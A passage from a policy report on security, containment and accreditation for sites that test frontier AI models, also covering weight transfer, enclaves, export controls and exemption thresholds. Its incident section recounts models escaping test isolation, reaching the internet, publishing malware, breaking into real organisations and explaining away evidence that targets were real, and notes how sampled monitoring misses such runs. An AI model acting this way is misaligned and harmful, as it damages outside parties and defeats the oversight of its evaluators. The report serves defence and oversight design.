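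To reduce these risks, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. They make the developer alone responsible for every technical control, such as hardware that processes the weights without exposing them, and make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for most of the others. This division suits testing over the developer's remote interface. If the evaluator ran the weights on its own machines, it would have to operate many of the technical controls itself, and the accreditor would have to check that it could.

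### What level of security a copy of the weights needs

RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale for the security of weights in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues define five levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably withstand:

- Security level 1 (SL1): amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal groups and insiders.
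- SL4: standard operations by the leading hacking organisations, chiefly state agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

RAND wrote the levels as recommendations for developers, so which one a testing site needs is a matter of judgement. A thief needs only one copy, so a site that holds weights should protect them at the same level as the developer does. If the developer is at SL4 and the evaluator is at SL2, a criminal group that could not break into the developer's servers can steal the same model from the evaluator. The same level of protection must also apply while the weights are in transit to the site and until the evaluator has deleted them.

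SL4 looks like the right target for the most capable unreleased models, but it is probably out of reach for a small evaluator. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Even SL3 would be hard for the imaginary British evaluator from earlier, which has a dozen staff. SL3 includes protection against insiders, and in a small team the person who administers the machines may also run the tests.

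A site that uses the developer's remote interface holds logins, transcripts and the test questions, but no weights, so SL2 might be enough for ordinary tests and SL3 for tests with dangerous content. White-box work through a controlled interface to the developer's servers falls somewhere in between. The evaluator holds no copy of the weights, but anyone who took over its session could learn a lot about the model.

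A claimed security level is worth little unless someone has checked it. Another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design options for AI developers. In the strictest option, a new federal body would approve each developer's security plan, inspect in person, require quarterly risk reports and have government hackers try to break in. In a milder one, an industry consortium would certify developers after an outside audit and regular scans for weaknesses. The report rates the first option high for security and the second medium-low, but the first would burden companies the most.

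These are proposals for developers rather than evaluators, but the methods would carry over to testing sites. For SL2, an accreditor could rely on documents, interviews and a commercial penetration test. Nobody can show from documents alone that a site would withstand a foreign intelligence agency, so an SL4 test would need attackers of comparable skill, most of whom work for governments. Mitch and colleagues suggest expanding developers' access to the US government's penetration testing and staff vetting programmes. A government that wanted private evaluators to hold model weights would have to offer them the same help.

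### When models under test reached outside systems

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face started in a test that OpenAI was running at its own site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to models that got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they relied on shared internal software that had one, and the models got out through previously unknown flaws in that software.

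OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents posting to an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, security staff opened an incident, closed one of the routes and removed exposed credentials. But the people leading the response did not know how important the message board was. Testing resumed, and the agents were back online by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

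OpenAI has since put two layers of network isolation around high-risk tests, one at the test environment and one at the wider computing cluster. Models in those tests may use internet material only from a stored copy, and only when a task needs it. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions and alert staff, who can end a test. OpenAI calculates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the calculation.

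After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all six to a test environment belonging to Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Neither company had noticed.

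Three organisations were affected. A model took credentials from the first and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. The second, a security company, was one of 15 victims of malicious software that a model had published and that stayed up for about an hour. In the third case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. The earliest case dates from April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that this case had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would ever have caught it without OpenAI's disclosure.

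How much the models are to blame is less clear. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend. A month later it also listed two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. Irregular held human oversight responsible in its own post-mortem, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

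The models' inconsistency matters more to an accreditor, because a site is not contained if it depends on the model to notice a mistake and stop. One model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Another suspected this but convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so it needed a way to keep the model to its task while online, rather than a better barrier around the test. Because the institute is one of the most experienced evaluators in the world, a customer might well have assumed that its testing arrangements needed no outside inspection.

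In each of these cases, the models ran with reduced safeguards, which is normal for a capability test. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in the Irregular cases. Evaluators therefore need the best containment for models in a state that developers would never release.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and also paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). By the end of August it had resumed outside tests under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to isolation, checks before each run, written limits and live monitoring. These are the most specific containment requirements that evaluators now face, but a single developer set them, and an evaluator who finds them unreasonable has nobody to appeal to.

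### A checklist for an accreditor

ISO/IEC 27001, the general international standard for managing information security, covers ordinary versions of most of the items below. An evaluator certified to it has already done some of the work, but the standard lets an organisation leave out controls that its own risk assessment finds unnecessary, and it was not designed for laboratories testing a model that might attack surrounding systems. In the table, "standard" means that an existing standard covers the item, "practice" means that a developer has adopted it, and "proposal" means that nobody is yet known to require it of testing sites.

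| Item | What the accreditor would check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Test machines can reach only the model's interface and listed destinations; staff confirm this before every evaluation | Standard for separating networks; practice for blocking the internet by default and for the repeated check |
| Staff vetting | Screening before anyone handles weights, dangerous test material or unreleased models | Standard for screening in general; proposal for levels matched to the model |
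| Credentials that expire | Each login belongs to a named person and one test, and ends automatically | Standard for removing access; proposal for automatic expiry at the end of a test |
| Logging | Complete records of prompts, actions and network traffic, with live monitoring | Standard for keeping logs; practice for monitoring the model's reasoning |
| Independent intrusion tests | Outsiders try to break in, and the model tries to get out under supervision | Standard in some industries for breaking in; practice for getting out |
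| Stop authority | Someone on duty can end any run, and a run ends by itself if nobody responds | Practice, partly still in development |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines and contacts for the developer, affected outsiders and the accreditor | Standard for handling incidents; proposal for telling outsiders and the accreditor |
| Sound tasks and written limits | Each task has a solution, and the prompt lists permitted targets and actions | Practice |

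The accreditor should test the network connection instead of relying on documents about it. Irregular and Anthropic both believed the environment was sealed, and Anthropic stated this in its prompts, so a document review would have found nothing wrong. A quick attempt to reach an outside address from each test machine probably would have shown that the environment was not sealed. The accreditor should also ask for a written agreement that names who closes each connection and who confirms that it is closed. When a test is split between two companies, this agreement would serve the same purpose as the written conditions for customers' premises in KPMG's accreditation.

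Logging is of limited use if nobody reviews the logs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. If it had sampled 10% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of picking at least one of the six bad runs would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Four of the six involved the same organisation and counted as one incident, and the other two were separate incidents, so the chance of picking up all three incidents would have been about 1 in 290. Catching incidents this rare reliably requires monitoring every run. Anthropic wants the monitor to follow the model's thinking as well as its actions and network traffic. An evaluator can do this only if the developer lets it see the thinking.

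Speed of response matters as much as coverage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The malicious software in Anthropic's case was public for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, so a response that took the full hour would have prevented very little of the damage. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. An accreditor should ask for a similar automatic stop, and for staff with the authority to stop anything the classifier misses. The evaluator would need to record stopped runs separately, because counting them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

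In a remote test, the developer and the evaluator both need to be able to stop the run, because either may be the first to see that something is wrong. The developer can cut off the model, and the evaluator can cut off the targets. OpenAI's experience in May and June also suggests testing whether a junior employee's warning reaches someone with the authority to act on it. An accreditor could stage a false alarm during its visit and see how long the site takes to shut down.

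Security tests must cover both attempts to break into the site and attempts by the model to get out. Accreditors can use established methods to test for break-ins. The payment card industry's security standard requires regular penetration tests, and CREST accredits companies that carry them out. To test whether a model can get out, Anthropic asks evaluators to have it look for weaknesses in the environment, without internet access and under close supervision. Evaluators should also instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The result is valid only for the model tested. A more capable model may get past a barrier that stopped an earlier one, so each new generation of models should trigger a fresh test.

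The last item in the table also matters for security. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Models that could not solve a task by permitted means looked for other means. In Anthropic's cases, too, a model looked elsewhere when it had trouble reaching its intended target. Faulty tasks are therefore a containment hazard as well as a source of misleading scores, and an accreditor can address both problems by checking that each task has a solution. Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("you do not have internet access"), since a claim can be false.

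There is no agreed deadline for reporting an incident. Anthropic identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in to its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. Hurel and colleagues propose that contracts require the parties to notify each other of incidents. An accreditor should also require the site to tell affected outsiders, who are not covered by those contracts, and the accreditor itself, which may need to suspend part of the site's accreditation.

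### What isolation costs

The surest form of containment is an air gap, meaning the site has no connection to any outside network. Security experts interviewed by Alspach in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* thought that tests of the models most capable of hacking may now need one. One of the people quoted is an executive of WWT, a technology company that sells the use of such a facility, but the Hugging Face attack somewhat supports their view, because OpenAI had restricted the network in the usual way and its models still got through.

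An air gap also cuts off the developer's remote interface, so an evaluator testing a closed model behind an air gap needs a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them. The strictest containment therefore requires much stronger protection against theft, because the weights are what a thief would most want to steal. Governments with classified facilities and developers on their own premises can provide that protection, but most private evaluators cannot. Anthropic's default for its outside testers is a compromise in which the test environment is sealed except for one connection to the model, and the login for that connection stays outside the environment.

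Some tests do not work in a sealed environment. Irregular argued in its post-mortem that evaluators cannot fully test a model's hacking ability without giving it internet access. Irregular sells such tests and had reason to defend its methods, but Anthropic also accepts that some evaluations may require the internet. An agent that normally looks up documentation, downloads software and adapts to what it finds will do worse offline, and its score will understate what it could do in an attacker's hands.

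An evaluator can instead imitate the internet with stored web pages and invented companies. This is safer and good enough for many tests, but a model may recognise the imitation and behave differently. In the Anthropic cases, models that had been told they were in a simulation also mistook real companies for part of it. A more convincing imitation makes it harder for a model to tell when it has left the simulation.

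A cheaper measure, costing an evaluator almost nothing, is to give the model clearer instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the same evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. But instructions can't block a model that ignores them. The customer setup might also make the model more cautious in general and lower its score, so an evaluator would have to check for this.

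Sealed testing is the sensible default, with live internet access only for questions that a sealed test cannot answer. For those tests, the evaluator should allow a short list of destinations and prove beforehand that its monitor stops a model that strays from them. Anthropic now decides case by case, with the evaluator, whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model strays. This condition is reasonable, but it gives the developer a large say in which tests of its own model go ahead. An accreditor could take over part of that decision by listing live internet tests as a separate item in a site's scope, with its own requirements. A developer would then find it harder to refuse an accredited site on security grounds.

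Small evaluators may be unable to pay for much of this. Volkov and colleagues suggest secure reading rooms like those that intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones and work freely inside but cannot carry data out. They believe such rooms would be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, but they left the cost analysis for later and did not know whether working in one would make people 20% less productive or ten times less productive. SecureBio had four days with Astra, so even a 20% loss would have taken most of a day. They also propose a less strict option, locked-down laptops that have no usable ports and connect only to the developer's system. An auditor could still copy what is on the screen, but only slowly. Both ideas protect the weights, but neither would contain a model that was attacking something over the network.

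If accreditors required every site to meet SL4 and maintain an air gap, almost no one except developers and governments could test frontier models, and developers would end up testing their own. Mitch and colleagues warn that excessive security requirements can shut out small firms, and they recommend matching requirements to an organisation's risk and capacity. If accreditors applied this to testing sites, a small evaluator could be accredited for remote tests in a sealed environment and do its white-box work at the developer's premises or at another accredited site.

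The remote tier need not be expensive, because expiring logins, written limits and a connection check before each run cost little more than staff time. The connection check alone would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. Preventing the OpenAI breach would have taken far more, because the models exploited flaws that nobody knew about. Only layered barriers, constant monitoring and people on call offer much protection against such flaws. As more models become able to find them, small evaluators will need some of these expensive measures even for remote tests.

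## Rules for moving models, tests and results

An evaluator that cannot keep a copy of the weights secure can still query a model remotely or work at the developer's offices. No US or EU rule in force specifies how a model should be moved to a testing site, so developers and evaluators settle this by contract. The procedures for moving weights described here are mostly proposals, though Google and several partners have piloted one of them. Export controls are law, and the US government has changed them repeatedly since January 2025. The system for recognising test results across borders comes from older industries.

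### Where the model meets the test

Whoever runs the computers on which a model answers test questions can usually read both the model and the questions. In remote testing, the developer runs them and receives every question in plain text. The questions may then end up in the training data of its next model, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. A model trained on the questions scores too high. A promise not to log the questions reduces the risk, but the evaluator can't check that the developer keeps it. The evaluator must also trust the developer about which version of the model is answering.

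If the evaluator travels to the developer, it can study the model's internals without the weights leaving the building. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this arrangement for its security but think it is not yet feasible as a general requirement, because no global authority oversees AI and governments may suspect foreign visitors of spying. Voluntary visits, such as Transluce's to OpenAI, avoid the legal problem, but they still put the evaluator's questions on the developer's machines. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many earlier proposals because they protect the developer's secrets but neglect the evaluator's. A dishonest developer that knew the questions could train its model to behave well, or to hide its abilities, when asked them.

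If the developer sends the weights to the evaluator's site, the evaluator can work in private, but the developer has to trust it with the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep its questions secret. In protected computing, both sides send encrypted material to a machine whose contents neither can read.

| Arrangement | What moves | Who must trust whom | Tests it allows |
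|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Questions and answers | Evaluator trusts developer not to reuse the questions and to run the right model; developer trusts evaluator with a login | Black-box tests, and grey-box tests if the interface supports them |
| Evaluator travels | Staff and test material | Evaluator trusts developer with its questions; developer trusts visitors with what they see | White-box tests, document reviews and interviews, if the developer agrees |
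| Weights travel | A full copy of the model | Developer trusts evaluator to guard and delete it; evaluator trusts that it is the right version | Any test the site's hardware can run, including secret and air-gapped ones |
| Protected computing | Encrypted weights and encrypted test | Both trust the chip maker, the cloud company and the software they have checked | Tests whose code both sides have approved |

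Remote queries are enough for most capability tests. The other three arrangements are worth the trouble when the evaluator needs to see the model's internals or when the test questions are themselves dangerous.

### Sending the weights, step by step

When a developer agrees to send an unreleased model to a government laboratory for a secret chemistry test, the two sides need a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the model, when, and what they did with it. Police keep a similar record for evidence.

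Before a model is transferred, an agreement should name the version, the site, the people with access, the permitted tests and the date by which the laboratory must delete the model. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality clauses with clear penalties and time limits, as long as these do not silence whistleblowers. The agreement should also define what counts as a copy, because otherwise the laboratory could delete the file it received and keep a fine-tuned version.

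The developer then computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and signs the hash. When the file arrives, the laboratory computes the hash again. If the two match, the file is the one the developer signed. The developer may still release a different model later. To check, someone would have to compute the hash on the machines that serve the public. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details.

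The developer encrypts the weights before sending them and sends the key separately. It can keep some control by storing the key in a device that releases it only to approved machines and only until the agreed date. On ordinary hardware, though, a running model is unencrypted in memory, where an administrator could copy it.

The laboratory logs each session in which it uses the model. If every log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, nobody can change an old entry without causing a mismatch in the hashes. Tlaie and Farrell suggest keeping such records on a blockchain, but lodging a daily copy with a third party would give much the same protection. The developer will want to see the log, so it should record users, times and data leaving the site, but not the secret test questions.

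Limiting the speed at which data can leave a facility also helps protect a model's weights from theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which is long enough for somebody to notice.

When testing ends, the laboratory destroys the key, which makes the encrypted file useless, and wipes any unencrypted copies, backups and fine-tuned versions. As proof, it can give the developer a signed certificate, the final log and the serial numbers of the wiped drives. The developer could also send someone to watch.

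Deletion certificates prove only that particular copies are gone. The laboratory can prove that it holds a file by producing the file's hash, but it cannot similarly prove that it holds no other copy, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Someone who copied the model before the wipe would still have it, and the certificate would look the same. The laboratory also keeps its transcripts, which could help someone train an imitation of the model. An accreditor should therefore give these certificates little weight and instead check who could have copied the weights while the laboratory had them.

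### Protected computing

Protected computing is meant to prevent copying. It uses an enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that outsiders can verify. The chip creates a new key for the enclave's memory when the enclave starts and destroys the key when it stops. The chip also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, which an outsider can compare with the hash of software they have inspected. This check is called attestation.

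In an early trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used an enclave set up by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours, but both the model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public. Trask and colleagues' pilot, published in November 2026, used a private model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and private questions from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Staff of the nonprofit AVERI judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private questions.

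In the method they describe, one party rents the machine, but the only special power this gives it is to switch the machine off. Both parties check the attestation, then upload their encrypted material and their code. Each reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. A party can hide some lines of its code if software confirms that those lines use only functions from a list of harmless functions that cannot send data out. The enclave releases the result to whichever party they agreed on and then shuts down, destroying the memory key.

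This is better evidence of deletion than a certificate, because the weights are never readable outside the enclave. But it depends on the chip being sound and on the approved software having no way to send the weights out.

The pilot did not fully meet these conditions. Gemini's code used proprietary functions that Google's engineers could not readily replace, so AVERI could not check all of the code but accepted the setup anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. In theory, an evaluator needs to trust only that the cloud company and the chip maker will not conspire against it. But Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, so AVERI had to trust the company it was evaluating. Renting the machine from a different cloud company and using an outside attestation service would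 remove much of this conflict.

Model size is another limit on enclaves. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. The pilot ran a commercial model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest frontier models need many chips working together, a setup Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They expect the protection to add less than 5% to the computing load and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. A human tester could question the model through an approved chat program, but would have to get new code approved to examine the model's internals in a new way.

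Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain models in hacking tests, because a model that altered its surroundings would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt. An accreditor should not rely on this yet. The chip measures software as it loads, so a model could exploit a flaw in running software without changing the measured files.

### When a model or an evaluator crosses a border

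In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS believed that no existing model qualified. It did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Sending covered weights to any other country would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused for countries outside a short list of allies.

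A foreign evaluator that only sent questions to a model would have received no weights, so the control would not have stopped it. Visiting evaluators were a harder case, because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The 2025 rule made an exception for permanent staff, but this might not have covered an evaluator on a six-week visit.

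The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced US model weights abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS wrote these conditions to prevent theft and diversion, but they could also have served as a minimum standard for a foreign testing site that held weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's investigative office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although people often call the announcement a withdrawal. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the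 government has five years to pursue a violation.

BIS removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The change took effect that day, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The United States no longer has a general export control written for model weights, but sanctions and other broad export rules still apply.

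The November rule tightened controls on chips instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. A Singaporean evaluator that wanted to run a US model at its own site might find it legally easier to receive the weights than to buy the chips.

Renting chips has become harder for some evaluators too. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, supplying chips for a data centre requires a licence if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100 chips, far more than most evaluations need.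 But it applies to the data centre's total for all such customers, so a Chinese evaluator with a small job could still be turned away.

The government can also restrict individual models without a general rule. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The standoff lasted about two weeks (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and the controls ended on 30 June.

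This order restricted evaluators more than the 2025 rule did, because it covered using a model as well as possessing its weights. A similar order could cut off a British institute halfway through a remote test, or bar some of a US evaluator's staff from using the model. Testing contracts should specify what happens to an unfinished evaluation if access stops for legal reasons.

### The 2024 plan for government test facilities

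In October 2024, President Biden signed *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), a national security memorandum that included a plan for moving models to government test facilities. Section 3.3(f)(iii) gave the Department of Energy 120 days to seek to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether AI models increase nuclear and radiological risks. The department would work mainly through the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, and coordinate with the National Security Agency and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

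The plan included infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, and an interface for human testers. It also called for the technical and legal tools needed for "rapid and secure transfer" of government, open-weight and proprietary models to the facilities. The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* did not give a procedure for the transfers or a way for the government to prove that it had deleted a company's model. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the memorandum speculated that at least one agency would quietly keep a copy of a model, and a deletion certificate could not rule that out.

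The Department of Energy welcomed the memorandum the day after it was signed, in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The 120 days ran out in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that the memorandum was meant to carry out. The department does not appear to have announced a working transfer system since then. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 deals with hacking, so it does not replace the nuclear testing plan.

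### Letting results travel

If another country accepts the first evaluator's result, the model may not have to move. Older industries do this through the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). National accreditors that sign it agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. If a laboratory accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, tests a helmet in Britain, a buyer in Japan can rely on the report without paying for a second test. The arrangement binds accreditors but not governments, so a regulator can still insist on a local test. ILAC and its counterpart for certification were due to merge into Global Accreditation Cooperation in 2026.

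The same route could work for frontier testing once a national accreditor accredits an evaluator, but none appears to have done so. The new status of Singapore's five accredited AI testers does not qualify them, because the AI Verify Foundation is not the national accreditor. CREST is not a national accreditor either. Recognition would also spread one accreditor's mistakes to other countries. If UKAS misjudged a hacking test, they would accept the results without checking the test themselves.

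California's SB 813 has a narrower clause on reusing reports. Where practicable, the state must let people use reports, assessments and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided they also meet California's own. The clause appears in the section on how organisations become IVOs, so it seems most useful to evaluators. A British evaluator could submit UKAS's assessment of its staff and methods instead of paying for another one. The clause helps developers much less, because SB 813 does not require them to undergo any test.

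In 2025, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to develop new tests together. Scale promised that developers "of all sizes" could have it test their models once and, if they wished, share the results with the international network of government institutes. It argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure.

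This would have helped small developers most, since they can least afford to repeat a test in several countries. But the announcement was only that developers could share results, and it did not commit any institute to accept them in place of its own tests. It mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding, but not weapons or loss of control. Scale's independence has also become harder to defend since June 2025, when Meta, which develops frontier models itself, bought 49% of the company. The government institutes have since run joint exercises and written shared guidance, but they have not announced a system for accepting one another's results or a private company's.

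### When the model changes

Mutual recognition works well for helmets because a factory makes thousands of nearly identical ones, and a test report stays useful until the design changes. By contrast, a developer can change an AI model's weights, instructions, tools or filters at any time after a test. A hash shows whether the weights have changed, but not whether the change matters. Two services with identical weights can also behave differently if one has weaker filters.

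Accreditation rules could require a new test only after a large change to a model. The 2025 export rule took a similar approach to closed models built on published weights. It did not control them if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. But the amount of extra training is a poor guide to when safety tests need repeating. A little fine-tuning, far below that threshold, can remove a model's refusals and could make a result about its safeguards out of date.

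A second laboratory could instead run a short check on the new version, but the check would need enough tasks to detect a meaningful difference. With only 40 tasks, as in the earlier capture-the-flag example, it could miss a rise in the true success rate from 30% to 40%.

For now, an authority could reasonably accept a foreign test result for one exact version of a model under stated settings. The test report would need to give the hash of the weights, the instructions, the tools and the version of any filters. The developer would also need to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, such as a year, and let the authority see the transcripts. Otherwise the authority could not rerun a doubtful test or find out why its own result differed.

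## Exemptions and lighter requirements

A developer can ask for lighter treatment on four grounds: it is small, its model is not very capable, a similar model has already passed an assessment, or no qualified evaluator is available. Each ground needs different evidence. An accountant can confirm a small developer's revenue, but someone has to run at least a few tests to show that a model is not very capable. A shortage of evaluators is not evidence about the model.

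California's SB 53 and the relevant parts of the EU AI Act are in force. Illinois's SB 315 is not yet in force, and the EU's Code of Practice and the US cyber review are voluntary. No US rule in force requires developers to let outsiders test a frontier model, so the US exemptions mainly affect what developers must publish and, from 2028, whether they need an audit.

### Who the thresholds catch

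| Rule and status | Trigger | Developers it catches |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million | Any developer of such a model; the heavier duties reach only the high earners |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, not yet in effect) | More than 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500 million for the annual audit | The largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
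| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, whatever the revenue | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the American threshold in about 290 days, and 1,000 chips would reach the European one in the same time.

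SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company with revenue of $400 million could therefore release a frontier model in California without telling the public whether any outsider had tested it.

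The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Money from investors is not revenue, so a company that had raised billions of dollars but had no product would stay below the threshold. A parent company's revenue counts, but a minority investor's does not unless the investor controls the start-up.

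According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also excluded foundation models below the computing threshold.

Illinois later adopted the $500 million revenue threshold for its own audits. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the law covers in practice. Google and Meta have revenue far above the threshold, so whether the law covers them depends only on how much computation they use for training. New York also uses revenue and training computation, but adds a condition that the computation cost more than $100 million, according to Levi and colleagues.

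The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to challenge it.

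*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, many of them too small to have trained a model in this class. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. They must still comply with the EU AI Act for any models it covers, but they have not committed under the Code to use outside evaluators.

### The exceptions in the EU Code

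A signatory may skip outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer model". Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the conditions. The developer first needs a reference model. This must either have been on the market before the safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then compares the new model with the reference:

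- The developer foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- The new model's scores on short benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. Small increases that do not materially raise the risk do not count.
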